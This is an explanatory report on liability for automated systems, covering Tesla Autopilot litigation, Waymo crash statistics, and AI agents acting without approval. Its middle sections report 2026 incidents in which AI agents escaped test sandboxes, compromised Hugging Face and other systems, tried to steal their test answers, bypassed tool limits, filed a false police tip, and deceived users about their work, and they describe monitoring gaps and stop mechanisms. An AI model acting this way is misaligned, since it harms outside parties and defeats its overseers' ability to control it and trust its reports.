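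In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after launch, and enforce age limits. Outsiders have otherwise had to piece together information about revenue and approvals from leaks and lawsuits. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders don't require any company to change its product.

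## Tesla and Waymo: who is responsible when a car drives itself

A car that steers itself can kill a bystander within seconds, whereas a chatbot's user usually decides what to do with its replies. People have been suing over automated driving for years, and the outcome of a case depends heavily on how much of the driving the company left to a human.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving work this way. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within certain areas and conditions, and the people inside are passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a taxi service at this level.

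Driver assistance is an easier business to enter than driverless service because the customer supervises the car for free and takes much of the blame after a crash. The operator of a driverless service has to build a car that can drive without that supervision.

### Two names and many warnings

Tesla began using the name Autopilot in 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). From 2021 its website also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat," though no Tesla on sale could do that.

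The warnings were more modest. Tesla (2025) listed them in a motion it filed after losing a trial in Florida. The owner's manual set out the system's limits, and drivers had to accept those limits on the touchscreen before first using Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Each time they used it after that, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention.

A warning like this in a manual can make driving safer if drivers heed it, but it can limit Tesla's liability even if they never read it. Under the Florida precedents that Tesla cites, a person who never read a warning can't blame the accident on its wording.

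### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He had set the cruise control to 45 mph, but was pressing the accelerator and had reached about 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had pulled over to look at the stars and were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and left Angulo with chronic pain and cognitive impairment.

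McGee settled with the victims' side. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate also sued Tesla, in Benavides v. Tesla. They argued that Tesla should have geofenced Autopilot, meaning blocked it from working on roads it wasn't designed for. They also said the car should have used a camera to check that the driver was watching, instead of relying on his hands being on the wheel, and that its emergency braking should have reacted to objects outside the lane. They also sued Tesla for failure to warn.

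The geofence is the most commercially awkward of these demands. A customer who has paid for Autopilot wants to use it on the road home, so blocking it there makes the car less appealing, even though the block could protect him if he is distracted by a dropped phone. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom cited Tesla's refusal to geofence the system despite known risks, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Singleton Schreiber. She ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted with "reckless disregard of human life" in pursuit of product development and profit (Fortune, 2025). The ruling let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

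Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, as it usually does in such cases. This defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so they could not be blamed for ignoring Tesla's instructions.

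### Marketing that the driver never heard

McGee, the driver, admitted that he hadn't heard or read the statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the plaintiffs relied on, and Judge Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before trial. Tesla's marketing was still relevant to the design defect claim. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it doesn't perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and Tesla's public statements can shape that expectation even if McGee missed them.

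Bloom therefore admitted Musk's general remarks about Autopilot but not those that were clearly about future or fully self-driving cars. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly brought up the excluded remarks. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that merely choosing the name Autopilot showed a willingness to mislead people, according to an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. At the close of evidence, Bloom ruled that Musk's statements couldn't support punitive damages because they hadn't caused the crash. The jurors then had to ignore those statements when setting punitive damages, after hearing about them for much of the trial.

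Tesla's best defense of its marketing is that McGee knew his car wasn't fully self-driving, that it wouldn't stop at a stop sign, and that he had to keep his eyes on the road.

The parties also disagreed about what the car did. McGee said it gave him no visible or audible warning, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida judge denies Tesla motion for summary judgement in wrongful death suit* (2025). Tesla says the car gave one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds, including a notice that cruise control would not brake while his foot was on the accelerator. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said the recovered data showed the car had detected the end of the road and the parked SUV but neither alerted McGee nor braked. She also accused Tesla of covering up the data. Tesla replies that the court rejected the claim that it withheld or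 destroyed evidence in bad faith.

According to Tesla, tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 showed that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. That is a good answer to the argument about braking but not to the argument for a geofence, because if the car had blocked Autopilot on that road, it wouldn't have needed to detect the SUV. It is hard to know whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had known the car wasn't steering itself. Plenty of people do that in ordinary cars, but the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot made him more willing to try it.

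### How $129 million became $243 million

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's family. Tesla owes only its own share, about $42.6 million ($23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the family). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which McGee's share of the fault doesn't reduce. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

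Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. Tesla argues that the cap should be based only on its $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution permits punitive damages no larger than its compensatory share, and that the jury overvalued the injuries.

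| If the appeals court accepts | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| A cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| A limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| The same limit, with total harm valued at $69 million | $22.8 million | $22.8 million | $45.5 million |
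| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |

The court could also rule that Tesla owes nothing, or order a new trial.

As it stands, the verdict would cost Tesla nearly twice what the jury thought all the harm was worth. The Constitution bars juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the case. That makes it hard to justify the amount as an economist might, by arguing that Tesla has settled or won most such cases and an occasional large award makes up for the harm it never paid for.

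### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, and its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending after that filing.

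Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked the court to erase the verdict, joined by Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Five weeks earlier, he had sued OpenAI, alleging that its product was defective and deceptively marketed.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, makes the most detailed argument against the punitive award. Florida requires clear and convincing proof of misconduct close to criminal manslaughter for punitive damages. The group says no Florida court has found such misconduct where the manufacturer met industry standards and worked to reduce the risk, and someone else was mainly at fault. It adds that the plaintiffs tried the case purely on strict liability, so the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's culpability.

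The punitive award looks vulnerable because a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), and a federal court applying Florida law has to take that ruling seriously. The argument about industry standards is less convincing, because Tesla also says its technology was ahead of the industry, and standards tend to lag behind the newest products.

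Tesla warns that such verdicts will make carmakers abandon safety features, and some might. But the plaintiffs mostly objected to missing limits, which a carmaker can address by adding a camera or a geofence while keeping the steering assistance.

### California's case against the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, challenged the names without having to link them to a crash. At a five-day hearing in July 2025, a lawyer for Tesla said the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that its cars need supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla had also argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the First Amendment protected them.

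Administrative judge Juliet Cox ruled against Tesla, placing the name Autopilot in a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers," as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV adopted her findings on December 16 but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

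Tesla had already added a warning to the other product's name, making it Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licenses, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla avoided a month without sales in the state by changing the wording.

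Tesla also went further than the DMV asked. Electrek reported that Tesla discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada in January and moved Full Self-Driving to a subscription. This removed the misleading name, but it also gave customers who want the car to steer itself a reason to pay for Full Self-Driving, the more ambitious system. Changing a name doesn't make drivers watch the road, and the DMV's remedy didn't require any new safety control.

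Tesla is still contesting the ruling in a lawsuit it filed against the DMV that same February, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. EVMagz reported Tesla's argument that the agency never proved that buyers believed the cars could drive without supervision. The crash cases give this argument some support, since at least one driver, McGee, didn't believe that. But laws against misleading advertising generally cover claims that are likely to mislead, even without proof that they misled anyone. If an agency had to wait for that proof, it would often come from crash reports.

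Buyers are also suing over money they paid for "self-driving" packages. To sue as a class, they usually have to show that all members saw the same claim, which is difficult when advertising runs in many places. But Tesla sells directly to customers, and its Autopilot page was typically the only detailed written description of the features. The court concluded that buyers of an expensive package were "highly likely to visit the website" (quoted in Tushnet 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). Tesla has asked the Ninth Circuit to break up the classes, saying there is no proof that every member saw the statement (Law360, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

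### Waymo has no driver to blame

After the Florida trial, Cummings said on a Bloomberg podcast that Tesla had avoided responsibility because "the driver was the scapegoat," and that a company whose cars really drive themselves won't have a driver to blame. Tesla attached the transcript to its motion as evidence that the jury had been inflamed.

Waymo is already in that position. It can still blame another motorist who runs a red light, but it can't blame the customer in the back seat. If a driverless taxi had run the stop sign on Card Sound Road and a jury had valued the harm the same way, the operator could have owed the full $129 million in compensation, three times Tesla's share. Waymo's remote staff can give a car extra information in an unusual situation, but they work on the company's behalf, so Waymo is responsible for their mistakes too.

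Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places.

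Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the areas where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

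The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human-driven vehicles and 0.67 for Waymo's. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 1,023 expected crashes for human-driven vehicles and 182 for Waymo's. The last adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmark is nearly three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rates in the two cities are fairly close. The benchmark is higher in San Francisco either because people there drive in worse conditions or because more of their crashes are reported to the police.

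The benchmark also includes drunk, exhausted and teenage drivers, many of them in old cars. That makes it the right comparison for judging Waymo's effect on injuries overall, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home would want a stricter one. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, using insurance claims over 25 million miles, partly provides this. It found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in newer cars, though it couldn't separate out the sober drivers.

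Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths on their own. Its cities get little snow, so there is little data on how its cars handle it. The data also combine many versions of its software, so if a recent update made the cars less safe, that could take a while to show up.

Outside researchers have reached a similar but less favorable result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the only city where Waymo's rate was higher. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but the two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

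### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A week later, it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

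Nobody was hurt in the incidents, so they wouldn't have changed Waymo's injury figures even if those figures had covered freeways. Driving into a closed construction zone is still dangerous, and a regulator that waited for injury statistics would act only after workers had been hit. California was right to treat a good record on city streets as weak evidence about this problem.

By November 30, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A company that operates its own fleet doesn't have to persuade thousands of owners to act on a recall, but until a fix exists, it has to decide whether to park the cars, limit where they go, or keep running them with a known fault.

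California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways with a single order to the company, which operates them. The state spent more than four years addressing the wording of Tesla's advertising, and during that time Teslas kept steering themselves on the same roads with their owners in charge.

### What carries over to software agents

Developers of AI agents face a problem similar to Tesla's. Users learn to stop checking an agent that usually works well, and a developer that markets its agent as a tireless employee can expect people to supervise it about as closely as they would a trusted employee. Even if the terms make the user responsible, a plaintiff can still argue that the inattention was foreseeable. Developers can also apply the equivalent of a geofence by limiting the accounts, files and websites that an agent can reach.

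Human supervision can work better in software than in a car because the supervisor can have more time to act. McGee had seconds to look up, whereas an agent can prepare a payment and wait until the next morning for somebody to approve it.

Responsibility is harder to divide for AI agents than for Waymo's cars. Waymo owns the car, runs the software and chooses the roads. With an agent, one company may supply the model and another the product built on it, while the customer decides which passwords to share. Much of the damage from agents will also be financial, and American courts are generally reluctant to award money under product-liability law when nobody has been injured and no property has been damaged.

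Waymo can compare its safety with that of human drivers because police have recorded crashes for decades and federal rules require Waymo to report its own. But a developer that says its AI agent makes fewer mistakes than an office worker has no comparable public record of how often office workers pay the wrong invoice or delete the wrong file.

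## AI agents that act on computers without step-by-step approval

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's instructions. Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to pay this month's invoices. The model chooses a first action, such as opening the inbox, and the software performs it and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose the next action, and this repeats until the model determines that the task is finished.

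A developer can make an agent ask for approval before every action, but few people would pay for that version. If a bookkeeper uses it to pay invoices, and the job takes 300 actions that she needs 20 seconds each to check, she will spend 100 minutes approving them and might as well pay the invoices herself. If the agent asks only before it sends money, she might see 15 prompts and spend five minutes.

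### Controls that replace the prompts

A developer that removes most approval prompts can limit the damage in other ways. The bookkeeper's agent could be allowed to open the invoices but not the payroll, so that no mistake affects anyone's wages. It could ask for confirmation only before acts that are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. A spending limit of $2,000 a day would cap the daily loss, although an error that went unnoticed for 30 days could still cost $60,000.

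Permissions and spending limits work even when nobody is watching the agent. A log of the agent's actions and a button that stops it prevent harm only if somebody notices the problem. A log that nobody reads may still help a plaintiff as evidence in a later lawsuit.

Confirmation rules that check each action separately can also miss problems that build up over several actions. An agent that needs approval only for payments above $500 can send three payments of $400 to the wrong supplier without asking. OpenAI described a similar problem with a model built for long tasks, in which each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

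OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring AI agents adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses. At that rate, a company that spends $10 million on computing power for its agents would spend another $2 million to monitor them.

### How OpenAI sells dots

OpenAI launched agents called dots on September 29, 2026. Each has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch page. Sam Altman said customers could delegate work as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff," as quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

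On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and advertised that they "find ways to help before you ask." *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the customer has just bought, checks the store's policy and requests a refund "once you approve." So OpenAI keeps a confirmation step for some acts, and it promises on its launch page that the customer stays in control.

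In their terms of use, software companies commonly make the customer responsible for whatever happens under his account and tell him to check the results. OpenAI has already relied on its terms of use against the Raine family. Such terms are written for a customer who supervises the agent, but the advertising gives him reasons to stop. Altman's comparison partly supports the terms, because an employer is usually responsible for what a chief of staff does at work. But an employer can interview and train a chief of staff, whereas a subscriber has to rely on what OpenAI says about how a dot will behave.

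How a company charges for an agent can also affect how often the agent asks for approval. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Meta's agent, Muse, is free, and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions. Every request for confirmation gives a shopper a chance to change her mind, which would cost Meta its cut. OpenAI sells dots by subscription, so it has less reason to rush a purchase.

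### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability to attack computer systems. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

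Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to Altman about the incident on August 3. They cite Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 hostile actions over several days (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They say the agent was trying to steal the answers to its own test and also got into accounts at four other services.

They allege that OpenAI didn't know its agent had escaped, and that it identified its own models as the cause only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. In OpenAI's chronology, an internal service failed on July 4, and staff began handling the matter as a security incident the next day, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since staff might have known something was wrong in their own systems without knowing the agents had entered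 someone else's.

### What the states demanded

The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve many records, including records of internal reviews, any earlier intrusions and staff complaints about test safeguards. They demanded that nobody at the company be punished for whistleblowing. They also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced attacks until it could show that it could run such tests in a controlled way.

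The demand for records may matter most, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. The letter cites press reports that monitoring was disconnected in some earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI's records would show whether those reports are true and who knew about the problems.

It is harder to say whether the tests should have stopped. A developer that never tested its models' hacking ability would be selling products whose dangers it didn't know. But the states asked for a halt only until OpenAI had better controls. The company says that immediately after the incident it had itself paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access.

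Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird accused OpenAI of playing down the breach and being vague about it (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later OpenAI was more specific, acknowledging that it had concentrated its monitoring on models in use by staff and on major training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune (2026), although it listed the incident first among the reasons for urgency in its announcement that day. OpenAI probably had little legal reason to separate the safeguards from the incident, because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

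Eight states sued OpenAI in October, citing the company's admissions about Hugging Face, Bernard and Hendrix reported. Iowa's extra count over agent testing fits the incident better than the consumer-protection claims do, because those claims usually depend on what a company told its customers, and Hugging Face was the victim of a test. Iowa will probably have to explain how a test that went wrong at a California company endangered people in Iowa, and the August letter was mostly about risk.

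### The delays OpenAI accepted

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trying tasks and having its attempts scored. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company said securing its research had brought "great cost and delays."

OpenAI paused development over safety, which Fortune reported it had never done before, partly because a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The framework committed OpenAI to a pause at that level, and OpenAI had made that commitment before it knew what it would lose by pausing.

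A second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a research agent gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after about 12 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

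Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff had 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was top-priority, they took five times as long. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and said it would never resume training the model involved.

On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Among other faults, the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. That would also be a serious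 commercial defect in an agent, because customers who delegate a task rely on the agent to tell them when the task is finished.

OpenAI launched dots the next day, running on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it described as much better aligned. The delays affected future models, while the current one went on sale. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had observed of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping." That was accurate, but scrapping a model weeks before release is still costly, and OpenAI, under pressure from rivals, had reasons to avoid it.

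### The November rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before it enters the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access, a rule Campbell (2026) had reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Teams of the company's strongest models continually test this isolation for weaknesses.

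OpenAI also built a central stop mechanism for research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and halts it automatically if the mechanism itself fails. It works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs. This addresses part of what went wrong in September, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor triggers a stop, so the mechanism saves little time if staff spend two hours deciding whether an alert is real.

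Once staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. OpenAI employees who use the company's coding agent normally have to run a program that checks for risky actions and refers those actions back to the user.

OpenAI gives customers a product with the internet access it denies to models in training. Its reason is that a research model hasn't finished its safety training, so the company has to rely mainly on isolation. After release, it relies more on the model's own alignment, filters and monitoring. Customers therefore depend heavily on the alignment tests, so the decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than either pause.

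OpenAI still applies these rules to itself. An internal advisory group can examine decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees the process. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the advisory group settles disagreements. This gives staff a clearer route than X's safety teams had when trying to find the right person at xAI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and states that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. But it says the company is still working toward full safety cases, meaning complete arguments backed by evidence.

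### Anthropic's searches and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. The company found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

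Anthropic's first search missed some records. In August, the company found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reported. Two weeks later, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training and some tests.

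On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

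In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so "minimal" is a fair description of its effect, but Anthropic can't take credit for that. A more convincing tip could have led detectives to pursue an innocent person.

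Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also built a filter for attempts to leave a test environment. The filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the figure doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do the same.

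### What each disclosure proves about monitoring

| Incident in 2026 | How the developer learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion, January | A later search of its records | About seven months |
| Hugging Face, July | After Hugging Face detected it, the states allege | Several days |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic found it afterward | About two months |
| OpenAI's research agent, September | Its own live monitoring | 12 minutes to the alert, then 2.5 hours to the stop |

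The September case is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring could detect a problem quickly, but also that its automatic stop didn't work. The Hugging Face case exposed a gap in what OpenAI monitored. Anthropic's cases show that it kept records complete enough to reconstruct events months later, which helps investigators but comes too late to protect anyone the agent has harmed.

Anthropic's search of 481 million records is more informative than catching any single incident, because it provides evidence about what didn't happen. But the first scan looked for signs of internet access and a Claude model judged the results, so the search would have missed any misconduct that neither step recognized.

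The number of incidents a company discloses depends partly on how hard it searches for them. Anthropic discovered its first three intrusions only because a rival's disclosure prompted it to check. A developer that has reported no incidents may not have searched for any. The states' lawsuits legitimately quote OpenAI's admissions against it, but other companies may conclude from this that they are safer not searching.

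### People who never accepted the terms

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose a customer tells an agent to tidy some shared folders, and the agent deletes the only copy of a supplier's designs, causing a $300,000 loss. The customer may have accepted terms that limit what the developer owes and send disputes to arbitration. The supplier never agreed to those terms, so it can sue the customer, the developer or both in an ordinary court. The terms can still decide whether the customer or the developer reimburses the other. If the customer has only $20,000, the supplier will want to recover from the developer.

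The supplier isn't bound by the terms, but it could still lose. It has to show that the defendant owed it reasonable care and that the defendant's carelessness caused the loss. The missing designs may also count as a purely financial loss, which is harder to recover. In the Hugging Face incident, there was no customer to share the blame, but the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI says nobody directed its agents to target Hugging Face.

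An outsider harmed by an agent may also never learn that an agent was responsible. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that OpenAI supports a law requiring developers to send prompt written notice to organizations whose security their models get past. It would apply when a model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information during development or evaluation. Hugging Face would have been entitled to a notice. The Philadelphia police probably wouldn't have been, because filling in a tip form that is open to anyone doesn't involve getting past security. Neither would the supplier, because the agent that deleted its designs was already on sale.

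## Anthropic: a changed safety pledge, a refused customer and vetted access

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made three decisions that tested its reputation for caution. It weakened its promise to pause development, a safeguard for everyone its models could affect. It refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes, despite serious consequences for the company. It also began selling its strongest model in two versions, with looser restrictions only for organizations it approves.

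Anthropic published the weaker safety pledge on February 24. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lift the military restriction.

### The old promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first published safety framework to set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. Legislators drew on these frameworks for laws such as California's SB 53.

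*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, an early description, said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety work fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made the promise more explicit. One of its thresholds was a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Such a model needed safeguards against misuse and theft, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If another model in training turned out to be equally capable before Anthropic had the security safeguards in place, the company promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard."

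The promise had exceptions. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection, and it expected that these would nearly always be enough. In a footnote, it also considered what it would do if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total danger, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." In that case it would admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. (OpenAI's framework has a clause on competitors too.)

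### The new wording

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), keeps the ASL-3 safeguards but commits the company to a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined such models as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay will last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will also delay until it matches them.

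Anthropic has not promised any delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. This is what people usually mean by an AI race, and it is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only with a clear lead, or to match rivals that all have strong safeguards |
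| If a rival is careless | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, while admitting the risk and lobbying for regulation | No promise to delay |
| Security against theft by foreign governments | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries of safety reports when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models as well |

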